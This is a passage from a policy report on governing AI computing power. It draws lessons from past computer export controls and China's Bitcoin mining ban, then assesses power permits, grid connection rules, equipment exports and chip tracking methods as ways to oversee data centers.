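By then the limit on single machines mattered less, because buyers could link cheaper ones into clusters. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. Clemson University and a research center in India both had clusters. In theory, seven to ten of the fastest ordinary processors were enough to reach the limit.

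In December 2000 GAO concluded that the controls were "ineffective" because they applied to individual computers. It also called MTOPS outdated because the measure depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored factors such as the time to fetch data from memory. A computer's actual performance could differ by a factor of two from what its MTOPS rating implied.

GAO also criticized the government's reasons for raising the limits. In a 1998 Stanford study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce departments, Seymour Goodman and two co-authors had identified 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report to Congress covered only 22. Officials also hadn't assessed what particular countries could do with the faster machines. GAO recommended that experts review other ways to control computing. The Commerce and Defense departments replied that they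 were already studying the matter but gave GAO no evidence of it.

The January 2002 increase led to the same dispute. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration justified the 190,000 limit by predicting that computers with 32 Intel processors would flood the market in early 2002 and pointing to clusters. GAO again found the increase poorly justified.

GAO's finding on clusters is stronger than its complaint about the missing analysis. A better report to Congress might have shown what the United States was giving up, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone from linking personal computers. Within about five years, controls meant to deny computing power were mostly making it less convenient. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move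 data by hand.

### Bitcoin mining and China's ban

The Bitcoin network rewards whichever miner first guesses a suitable number, so a miner's income depends on its share of the hashrate, the number of guesses all miners make per second. Only chips designed for this calculation can compete.

Production of Bitcoin mining chips is at least as concentrated as production of AI chips. Bitmain has 82% of the market and the top three companies have over 99%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), which surveyed 49 mining companies with nearly half of the world's hashrate. Electricity makes up more than 80% of miners' cash operating costs. Bitcoin mining used about 138 terawatt-hours a year by mid-2024, an average of nearly 16 GW. AI data centers worldwide would have drawn about as much power in late 2025 if they ran at half their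 capacity.

Bitcoin miners in China moved their machines between Xinjiang and Sichuan every year for cheap power. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) uses location data from four mining pools, which combine the work of many miners. In the 2020 rainy season, the share of Chinese mining in Sichuan, a southern province with plentiful hydropower, rose from 14.9% to 61.1%. The share in Xinjiang, where miners mainly used coal power, fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

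In June 2021 the Chinese government banned cryptocurrency mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that worldwide hashrate fell by 38% that month. Data from mining pools showed almost no mining in China in July and August.

Chinese mining didn't really fall to zero. Miners can hide their location by routing their internet traffic through another country. In August 2021, Germany and Ireland together appeared to have more than 9% of the world's hashrate, although Rauchs found little or no evidence that mining was growing in either. If most of that share came from disguised Chinese miners, China still had several percent of the total. The worldwide drop in hashrate is better evidence that the ban had a large effect, because rerouting traffic doesn't change the worldwide total.

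China's ban reduced worldwide hashrate only briefly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it had almost fully recovered by late December 2021 and set a record in February 2022. American hashrate rose from 26 exahashes per second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses) in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of this increase came from machines relocated from China, but nobody counted how many, and American mining had been growing quickly before the ban.

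Some mining also moved to Kazakhstan, whose share of world hashrate rose from 8.2% in April to 18.1% in August. After repeated power outages late in the year, its government raised taxes on miners and began shutting down unregistered ones.

China's share also recovered. Cambridge's country data end in January 2022, so later figures come from Hashrate Index, an industry source, as reported by GulfBase (2025) and Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*.

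| Date | China's share of world hashrate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | 0% reported | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| October 2025 | 14% | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

The jump to 22.3% in a single month was too fast for miners to have built new hidden sites. Cambridge thinks many had kept working in secret and then stopped disguising which country they were in.

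China's share of mining fell after 2021, but its total hash rate appears to have grown. Cambridge's American figures imply a world total of about 149 exahashes per second in January 2021. If the total was similar in April, China had about 69 before the ban. It had about 40 in January 2022, and Philpot's estimate for 2026 is 115. At the average machine efficiency in mid-2024, that would draw 3.2 GW, or about 1.9 GW if newer machines kept cutting the electricity needed for each guess, with efficiency improving by 24% a year. Five years after China officially banned mining, its miners would be using about as much power as all of Huawei's 2026 AI chips would need.

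Some of this mining isn't hidden from officials. The Reuters story that GulfBase carried describes miners using electricity that Xinjiang can't send to other regions, and spare capacity in data centers that local governments had overbuilt. China also never banned making or selling mining machines. Canaan, the second-largest maker, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. The state could probably remove more of this mining if it tried harder, and Philpot reports that enforcement in Xinjiang is still reducing it.

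### What the cases suggest about denying chips

The computer controls failed because buyers could get around a limit on each machine by linking more of them. Huawei does the same when it connects 384 weak chips to match Nvidia's systems. But in 2000, companies expected to make tens of thousands of the latest processors and systems each month for ordinary customers, whereas Huawei's computing output in 2026 will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Linking Huawei's chips doesn't give China any more of them. The remote-access rule of November 2026 also counts linked data centers together, so it avoids the mistake GAO found.

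Alternative suppliers are also harder to find for AI chips than for centrifuge parts. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the international nuclear control list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A country that wants a few bombs can also manage with old centrifuge designs, even though Urenco's machines eventually did about a hundred times as much work as early models, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. A company competing to build the best AI model can't settle for chips a hundredth as good.

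When a few companies supply most of an input, a government can limit access to it, but only if it restricts their sales. Three companies sell nearly all Bitcoin mining machines, and China could have restricted their sales at home. It banned mining but let the manufacturers keep selling, which made it easier for miners to replace their equipment and start again.

Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison for worries about a fixed capability, such as a model that helps people make a weapon. The centrifuge cut the electricity needed for enrichment about fiftyfold. If AI algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips by 40%, the electricity needed for a given AI capability falls fiftyfold in less than two years, or in almost 12 with better chips alone. The sixfold rate is very uncertain, but even a much slower one would weaken a fixed limit in far less time than the decades that old diffusion plants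 stayed in use.

Limits on the size and number of frontier data centers would more plausibly last about as long as enrichment controls than as long as the 1990s computer controls. Ordinary customers paid for the faster processors that made the computer controls ineffective, so foreign buyers only had to wait. China has to develop its own chipmaking tools and memory factories, much as countries seeking enrichment had to develop or steal centrifuge designs. This usually takes many years, though China has far more money and engineers than most countries that built centrifuges.

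Belfield proposes an agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import advanced AI chips only if they accepted common rules and inspections. The concentration of chipmaking makes this easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment. But it relies on countries wanting more chips, and a country with no spare electricity might not want them unless they were much more efficient than the ones it had.

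### What they suggest about tracking

The CIA could measure Soviet enrichment from electricity use because every plant turned electricity into bomb material at a similar rate. AI data centers vary much more. SpaceX's Colossus 2 does about 2.5 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's site at Horinger, and better algorithms can make the same computing more useful. An outsider who knows only a site's power use can estimate how many chips it might hold, but not how capable a model it could train.

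Frontier sites are large enough to find because their power use is much closer to a diffusion plant's than a centrifuge plant's. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts of IT power, close to what the diffusion plant at Verkh Neyvinsk drew, and Belfield expects a frontier training run to need about 5 GW by 2030. A cluster at the threshold of the remote-access rule needs about a megawatt, so its power use would be as hard to pick out as a small centrifuge plant's. If developers split a large run among a dozen sites, each site might still be big enough to see, but an outsider would have trouble telling that the sites were working together.

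Finding a site by subtracting ordinary demand from a region's supply would also be harder now. A one-gigawatt data center would account for little more than 1% of record demand in Texas, compared with a seventh of generating capacity in the Urals. Satellite images help more, although experts took months to interpret early aerial photographs of Soviet plants, according to *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account.

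Governments can also hide some physical signs. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the science director of the Soviet bomb project, asked to move its first plutonium plant beside a lake. Lake water could cool the plant without cooling towers, which would have produced visible clouds of steam. Cottier and Bye relied partly on vapor and spinning fans to judge which buildings at Horinger were in use. The company there had no reason to hide these signs, but a government breaking an agreement might design its facilities to avoid them.

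Bitcoin mining shows the risk of relying on what owners report. Miners easily disguised their internet addresses, so the location data were least reliable immediately after the ban, when officials would have needed them most. Canaan's sales figures were a clearer sign that mining was returning, but they came years later and didn't show where the machines were. For AI chips, officials can check sales records and inspections against each other, which they can't do with a reported internet address.

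An inspection schedule has to match how quickly an operator could break the rules. The enrichment plant in Goldston and colleagues' example could produce material for several bombs between monthly visits. Training a frontier model often takes more than 100 days, which gives inspectors more time. But an existing cluster can run a finished model immediately, so infrequent visits are less suited to enforcing limits on how people use AI.

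### What they suggest about power-side levers

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows that a state can shut down most of a large, power-intensive industry in about a month, whereas a ban on chipmaking tools takes years to have a similar effect. But the mining ban applied only in China, and worldwide mining recovered within about six months. The United States can use chip controls to limit computing in another country, while its permits and grid rules affect only domestic sites.

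AI companies would find it harder to move than Chinese miners did. Miners could truck their machines to another province each year and plug them in at small, scattered sites. The newest AI racks each draw 120 kilowatts or more and need special cooling, and a large training cluster needs very fast links between its chips. If a government disconnected a gigawatt site, the owner might wait years for a similar grid connection elsewhere. The owner could sell or move the chips sooner, but might need an export license to ship them abroad. Chinese miners faced no comparable barrier, so a power ban on AI would be more effective if the same government also controlled chip exports.

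Electricity taxes work much better against Bitcoin miners than they would against AI companies, for whom power is a small part of their costs. When Bitcoin's price fell in 2026, owners of older machines switched them off because they could no longer cover their power bills.

A mining ban can also leave the government free to keep mining. Venezuela reaffirmed its ban in May 2026 while its power grid was under strain, yet the country's estimated hashrate rose by about a fifth. Philpot attributes the rise mainly to state mining, which uses electricity that the grid can't deliver to other users. A power limit on private AI companies could likewise leave a state's own AI program unrestricted, and rival governments would have good reason to suspect that it did.

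Grid connections also stay valuable after their first use ends. Publicly traded Bitcoin mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing, and many are converting their mining sites. American hashrate fell by about 30 exahashes per second (roughly 0.8 GW at the mid-2024 efficiency) between March and June 2026, partly because of these conversions and partly because mining had become less profitable. A site approved for Bitcoin may now house an AI data center, even though the official who approved it never made a decision about AI. A government that wants to use grid connections to control AI would therefore need permits that specify what the site may run and require a new review when that changes.

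## The policy record: permits, grid connections and power equipment as levers

Since 2025, American officials have attached many conditions to the land and electricity that data centers need. Only one major federal order applied to the AI models inside them, and it lasted six months. Nearly all the other conditions concern electricity bills, blackouts, water and noise. These conditions are still the best evidence of what a government could get from AI companies in return for electricity.

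### Who can approve or refuse a data center

A large American data center needs several approvals, and the bodies that grant them have different legal powers.

| Who | What they control | What they can normally demand |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Wires and substations serving the site | Payment for upgrades, deposits, technical data |
| Regional grid operators | Grid studies and emergency cuts | Proof that the project is real, ability to reduce power use |
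| State utility commissions | Retail prices and terms of service | Fair sharing of costs, reliability measures |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Interstate transmission and wholesale power | Reasonable terms that don't unfairly favor some customers |
| Cities and counties | Zoning and building permits | Limits on location, noise, height and traffic |
| Environmental agencies | Air and water permits | Limits on emissions and water use |
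| Landowners, including the federal government | The site | Any lawful term that a tenant will accept |
| Countries that export power equipment | Turbines, transformers and batteries | An export license, with limits on use and resale |

Most American utilities are monopolies with a legal duty to serve everyone in their area on similar terms. A utility can charge a data center for the substation it needs, but it would have trouble refusing service because of what the customer computes. Cities and counties have more freedom to refuse, but their reasons have to concern land use. The US Supreme Court also requires any land or money they demand from a builder to fit the project's effects. A county can require a developer to muffle its generators, but it would struggle to defend a zoning rule about testing AI models.

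Landlords have the most freedom to set conditions because a tenant can always turn down the contract. The US government owns a great deal of land, and it tried to trade electric power there for conditions on AI.

### Federal land

In Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025, President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites they could lease to AI developers. The developers would pay for construction and bring enough new clean power to match their use. They would also have to meet government security standards and work with government evaluators to assess the risks of the models they trained there.

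President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, speeds up federal permits for large data centers, including those that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, and for the power plants and lines that serve them. It still offers federal land but drops the terms on evaluating models. A day later the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

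Nobody built a data center under the January terms, so it is unclear whether developers would have accepted them. A financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests they would have if the sites saved enough time. The model estimates what various setbacks would cost a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its life.

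| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | About $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

Delaying a data center by a year costs far less than the year's revenue of about $2.4 billion, because the center still earns most of that money later. Even so, opening a federal site three months sooner would be worth about $178 million to its developer, probably many times the cost of letting evaluators test the developer's models. Strict security could use up more of the gain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues relied mostly on public data and consider the general pattern more reliable than any one figure.

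### The federal large-load proceeding

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting users of 20 megawatts or more to the grid. Twenty megawatts can power about 13,000 H200s. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, Wright proposed fourteen principles, including standard studies, penalties for dropping out, and a requirement that new users pay the full cost of grid upgrades. The principles the firm describes all concern engineering and cost.

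FERC had historically declined to regulate how large users connect, and the proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments. On June 18, 2026, it chose a narrower course and ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules within 60 days or propose changes. In FERC's own summary, the changes should cover five subjects:

- faster studies of requests
- who pays for transmission
- data centers with their own generation
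- services for users that can reduce their demand
- studies of power plants built near large users

FERC left the siting of power plants and the terms of retail service to the states, and it kept Wright's proposal open in case the regional approach fails. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. The Department of Energy (2026) nevertheless welcomed them as a way to deliver power faster while protecting other customers from higher bills. Commissioner David LaCerte said that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators didn't act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

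FERC soon showed how little room the law leaves. PJM had planned to cut power to large users that hadn't brought matching new generation. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on state authority and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A rule that treated data centers differently according to their AI models would face both objections. It would also be harder to defend, because PJM could at least argue that its plan protected the grid. Such a rule would probably need a new law from Congress.

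The grid operators filed their large load interconnection proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM now wants to study new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, lets large users connect for up to seven years without a guarantee of constant power, according to Foley & Lardner. If grid operators can reduce a data center's supply at short notice, this kind of service could later give a government a physical means of stopping a training run there, though the government would still need legal authority to do so.

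### The Texas freeze

Texas passed its own law, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. New users of 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for a grid study, disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and report their backup generators. Those that connect after 2025 must also accept disconnection in a grid emergency. The state's utility commission adopted connection standards in September 2026, but only after dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

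In a letter of August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to stop new data center connections until they had audited every data center seeking one (Abbott 2026). Connection requests had reached 474 GW. Data centers accounted for about 90% of that, and their requests had tripled since the previous October. Abbott also complained that some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use.

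DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported that ERCOT paused approvals the same day and expected to finish the audit by December. In a presentation to the commission, ERCOT (2026) listed 17 large data centers and cryptocurrency mines that had completed every step except final approval to switch on. Their combined peak demand was expected to reach 6.6 GW within five years, about five times what the 879,000 chips licensed for China would need. At the rate in the Carnegie model, delaying that much capacity by three months would cost almost $12 billion, though the true cost is lower because many of the sites would take years to reach full size.

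Within a week, operators including Skybox Datacenters and the Bitcoin miner Mara had committed to Abbott's standards, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Sonal Patel, 2026). *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze* (Penrod, 2026) reported that executives at Sempra, the parent of the Texas utility Oncor, supported the pause because public opposition was growing.

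Cooperating may have required little of developers. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) lists questions about subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbors and ownership. On August 19, state regulators told legislators that they had no explicit authority over these community questions and would rely on voluntary statements from developers (Warner and Thornton, 2026, *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes*). Policy watchers doubted that the audits would do much to curb growth (Cobler, 2026, *Texas’ data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*).

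The freeze also left out a lot of computing. It didn't affect data centers already running, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, and ERCOT continued to connect sites of 25 to 75 megawatts. In April, 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size had been in the queue, with a total demand of 8.8 GW. Based on Epoch's figures for overhead, a site just under 75 megawatts could run about 44,000 H200s, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 67 days. A threshold that makes sense for protecting a grid can therefore exempt a data center able to train a frontier model.

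Texas environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT must report on its audit by December 10, and the commission will meet a week later. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, expects the commission to seek wider powers over data centers when the legislature convenes in January 2027.

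The audit's questions about people and companies are the most useful part for AI governance. Abbott wanted to know who owns and controls each project, and ERCOT can ask some developers for a binding contract with the company that will use the site. Some data centers had ignored the state's survey, but operators were eager to cooperate once a grid connection depended on their answers. A government could likewise require developers to disclose which AI companies will occupy large data centers before connecting them to the grid.

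### Local opposition and the courts

Local governments have stopped or slowed more projects than any rule about AI has. Goldman Sachs counted 86 data center projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to local opposition, according to Mills. The count leaves little doubt that local officials and residents can hold up construction, but it doesn't separate cancellations from delays or give the projects' size, so it can't show how much computing the country lost.

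More local governments are pausing data center applications altogether. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025. In September 2026, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted for a pause, DCD reported.

Courts give local governments some room to pause or refuse data centers. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, so a county can usually pause applications while it writes new rules. Refusing a particular project is riskier. In September 2025 Saline Township, Michigan, declined to rezone farmland for a data center of more than a gigawatt. The developer and landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled within weeks, and the project went ahead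 for OpenAI and Oracle.

Opponents of data centers also win lawsuits. In August 2025, a Virginia judge canceled the rezoning for a huge campus in Prince William County because officials had not given proper public notice. Both cases were decided on zoning law, so the judges had no reason to consider what AI companies would do in the data centers.

### Energy reporting in Europe

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year on their energy, water and waste heat, as well as their server capacity, storage and data traffic. Their grid connections do not depend on this information. 500 kilowatts is enough for about 390 H200s, roughly half the size of cluster that the American remote-access rule covers.

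Europe's reporting rule therefore reaches smaller clusters than the main American rule on rented chips. But the EU publishes only combined figures, keeps each site's data confidential and exempts data centers used only for defense or civil protection. It also doesn't ask operators which AI chips a site contains or who uses them. Adding those questions would be technically easy, though the Texas survey suggests some operators wouldn't answer without a serious penalty.

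### Where data centers go when power is refused

A developer that is refused power in one place can look for it in another, sometimes just across a city boundary. In August 2025 Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center, or to supply it with water. The developer switched to a cooling system that needs little water and continued with the project outside the city.

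Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when they were using about 7% of its electricity. It reopened applications in 2022 for very efficient data centers that would benefit its economy, and in 2023 it awarded four companies about 80 megawatts in total. By then other developers had gone to Johor, the neighboring Malaysian state, where land and power were cheaper. Johor had about 10 megawatts of data centers in 2021 and more than a gigawatt built, under construction or planned by 2024. The pause protected Singapore's grid and let the government select which data centers to allow, but computing in the region kept growing.

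Singapore's permits applied only within its borders, but American chip rules now also cover the data centers that went to Johor, because exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia.

In 2021, Irish regulators began favoring data centers that could generate their own power, reduce demand when asked, or locate away from congested parts of the grid. The grid operator said it didn't expect to offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028. Yet data centers' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, as companies with existing agreements filled their sites. A freeze on approvals can therefore take years to affect electricity use.

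Conditions on grid connections would also miss sites that generate their own power, which could include many of the largest ones if SemiAnalysis's forecast is right. Those sites still need air permits, but enforcement can be slow. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025.

A national power limit could also push AI companies abroad. In late 2024 the Institute for Progress warned that AI data centers worldwide might need over 130 GW more power by 2030, while American generation was on course to grow by only 30 GW. If that continued, the institute expected most new AI capacity to go to other countries, which would weaken American oversight of the most powerful models. That hasn't happened so far, partly because companies built their own power plants, as the institute had recommended. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the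 American share of high-performance AI computing at around 75% in 2025.

Further delays could weaken the American lead. The Carnegie model ranks the United States second among ten countries for the value of a new data center, behind the UAE. With one more year of delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The ranking does not account for the war with Iran, which could set the UAE back. It is also based on a mid-sized site, and a company building a frontier cluster may have other reasons to stay in the United States, including security.

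Some companies hope to avoid permitting and grid constraints by putting data centers in space. Starcloud, an American startup, launched a satellite carrying an H100 in November 2025, and Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million computing satellites. Generating a gigawatt in orbit would take about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels at 30% efficiency, and the data center would also need radiators to remove heat. No zoning board or utility could block such a system, but governments license launches and radio frequencies, so the US government might find an orbital data center easier to control than one on the ground with its own gas plant.

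### Turbines, transformers and batteries

Export controls on equipment are the only form of power control that governments can apply to data centers in other countries. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. The three governments already cooperate on technology controls, and could in theory require a foreign data center to accept inspections before it received a turbine.

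A rule on turbine sales would be much weaker than a control on EUV tools, because buyers can turn to smaller engines, fuel cells or solar power. A turbine also lasts for decades, whereas an AI chip becomes outdated within a few years, so the turbine seller has fewer chances to impose new terms. The seller keeps some influence through spare parts and maintenance. Because the same turbine can supply a city, refusing to sell it could cause blackouts for people who have nothing to do with AI.

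Turbines have been diverted before, despite their size. Siemens sold four gas turbines to a Russian state company for a power plant in southern Russia, and in 2017 they turned up in Crimea, where EU sanctions prohibited them. Siemens sued in Moscow to get them back and lost. The turbines were easy to find, but nobody could make Russia return them.

A turbine embargo would hardly affect China, since most of the capacity it adds is solar and wind. The United States is more exposed to restrictions on power equipment. Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm, estimated in 2025 that imports met about 80% of American demand for large power transformers. Most came from friendly countries, including Mexico and South Korea, so China couldn't simply cut off the supply. But only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel that transformer cores need.

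Batteries are a greater weakness. Chinese factories make nearly all the world's lithium iron phosphate cells, the main type in grid batteries, and dominate every stage of solar panel production. Solar panels and batteries are often the quickest way to get power without relying on the American grid, so developers in a hurry may depend on Chinese suppliers.

Beijing has already used export licenses to control supplies for power equipment. In April 2025 it began requiring them for yttrium, which turbine makers use in the coatings that protect blades from heat. In October it announced controls on some advanced batteries, battery materials and battery-making equipment, then suspended them a month later in a trade truce. The October controls didn't cover ordinary grid-storage cells, but they covered supplies that an American company would need to make its own.

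The United States has struggled to reduce its dependence on Chinese power equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration barred some utilities from buying certain Chinese grid equipment, and the Biden administration withdrew the ban in 2021. A broader ban now would also slow the construction of data centers. If the United States and China began withholding power equipment from each other, China would probably lose less.

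### Power levers compared with chip levers

| | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The US can restrict foreign-made chips if their makers use American technology | Permits and grid rules stop at the border, and only equipment controls go further |
| Precision | Officials can single out a chip model and a buyer | Officials can single out a site, but not the AI work inside it without further rules |
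| Speed | A ban stops new deliveries but leaves installed chips running | A freeze stops new sites, and disconnection can stop existing ones |
| Suppliers | One to three companies control many steps | Three companies lead in large turbines, but there are many other sources of power |
| Companies at home | Export controls mostly don't apply | Permits and connection rules apply to foreign and American companies alike |

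These differences make power a poor substitute for export controls. If American developers ran out of electricity, Washington would gain influence over them, because they can't easily get several gigawatts abroad, but it would gain no new way to limit computing in China.

Control over electricity in the United States is spread across roughly 3,000 utilities, plus state commissions and thousands of local governments. Any one of them can delay a project, but no single agency can make them all ask for the same safety test. Coordinating a few chip designers and manufacturers would be far easier.

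### Should governments attach AI conditions to power?

Power-based conditions could fill a gap that chip export controls leave. An American company can buy Nvidia chips and train a dangerous model in Ohio without applying for an export license. A condition on electricity would cover that company whether it used new Nvidia chips, secondhand ones or chips of its own design. If the company broke the terms, officials could reduce its electricity supply while leaving the hardware intact.

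Companies also have a strong reason to accept conditions while power is short. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster approval for data centers that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments. They argue that governments able to shorten delays will have "significant flexibility to shape the bargains they strike." Congress could offer the same faster approval to companies that register their large clusters, identify major customers, admit inspectors and test their most capable models. Developers who refused could still build but would wait longer.

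The offer works only if the government can save developers time. An official can speed up a permit application but not the delivery of a transformer that won't be ready until 2030. If a company can get power sooner from its own generators, it has no reason to accept the conditions, so a rule would need to cover off-grid sites as well as grid connections. It would also need to be federal, because states competing for investment might undercut each other.

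Better algorithms and chips would quickly make any fixed threshold in megawatts outdated. Conditions would also have to follow a site as its use changed. Utilities have no staff who can judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

Political control is another reason for caution. Texas would not approve bringing any large data centers online until after the November midterm elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. An official with broad power to disconnect AI companies could use it to reward allies or punish critics. Disconnecting a data center could also disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on it, so officials might hesitate to do so even after a serious violation.

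On balance, power-based conditions are worth trying for registration and inspection at large American sites, but they are a weak way to enforce limits on particular models. A specialist AI agency should set the conditions, and the only role of utilities should be to cut power under a court order or a clear legal rule. The best time to introduce the conditions is before the expected shortage of 2027 and 2028. If the government wrote them into long-term leases or connection agreements, they could remain in force after electricity became easier to get.

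## Technical evidence: what chip tracking and power monitoring can each detect

Registration and inspection help only if an outsider can check what developers report. The outsider can use a chip inventory to work out how much computing a developer could do, and a power meter to get a rough idea of how much it is doing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" methods exist as working systems or prototypes. "Near-term" methods need engineering but no new science. Methods that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only ideas. The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, so chipmakers may be further along in private.

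| Method | What it can establish | Ansari's rating | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term | Some foreign data centers already keep inventory logs for BIS |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Currently deployable | Routine in export enforcement and arms control |
| Timed location check | How far a running chip can be from a known server | Near-term | Prototype on H100s |
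| Secure on-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Requires R&D | Designs only |
| Power monitoring | A site's size, and perhaps its type of work | Currently deployable for size | Image-based estimates, tests on one chip, simulations of a whole site |

### Registries and inspections

A registry records each chip's serial number, owner and location. Starting at the factory is easiest because fewer than two dozen plants made chips finer than 14 nanometers in 2023, according to Ansari. Following the chips afterwards is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes customers who buy directly from Nvidia, from server makers such as Dell, or through a few big distributors that supply many small resellers. Adding up American export filings gives total deliveries, which may differ from what a data center holds today. BIS already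 requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers in one preapproval program, and could ask other buyers for the same.

Somebody then has to check the registry against the actual chips. Inspection visits work well but cost too much to be routine, and inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China and deceive inspectors.

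Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper check, in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Operators are used to removing chips. At one American computing center with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. The chance of discovering a problem is:

chance that at least one requested chip is missing = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

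Here f is the share of chips that have left the site and n is the number requested. If 10% are gone, 30 requests have a 96% chance of including a missing chip. If 1% are gone, it takes about 300 requests to reach 95%. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so BIS would need about as many requests to check an owner of a million chips as to check an owner of ten thousand. That makes this method especially useful if chips become plentiful.

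### Location checks

A location check uses a secret key stored in the chip. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses its key to return an answer that proves its identity. No signal can travel faster than light, so the response time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a request and gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route could also explain it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that combining delays from several servers gives a better estimate of the location.

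Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. According to The Decoder, Nvidia has built its own version, an optional program that estimates which country a chip is in from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald think a system for export controls could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. The longer estimate seems more realistic if rival governments have to trust the results.

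Chip tracking would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest server estimate comes to about $14 a year for each of the 879,000 chips that BIS licensed for China.

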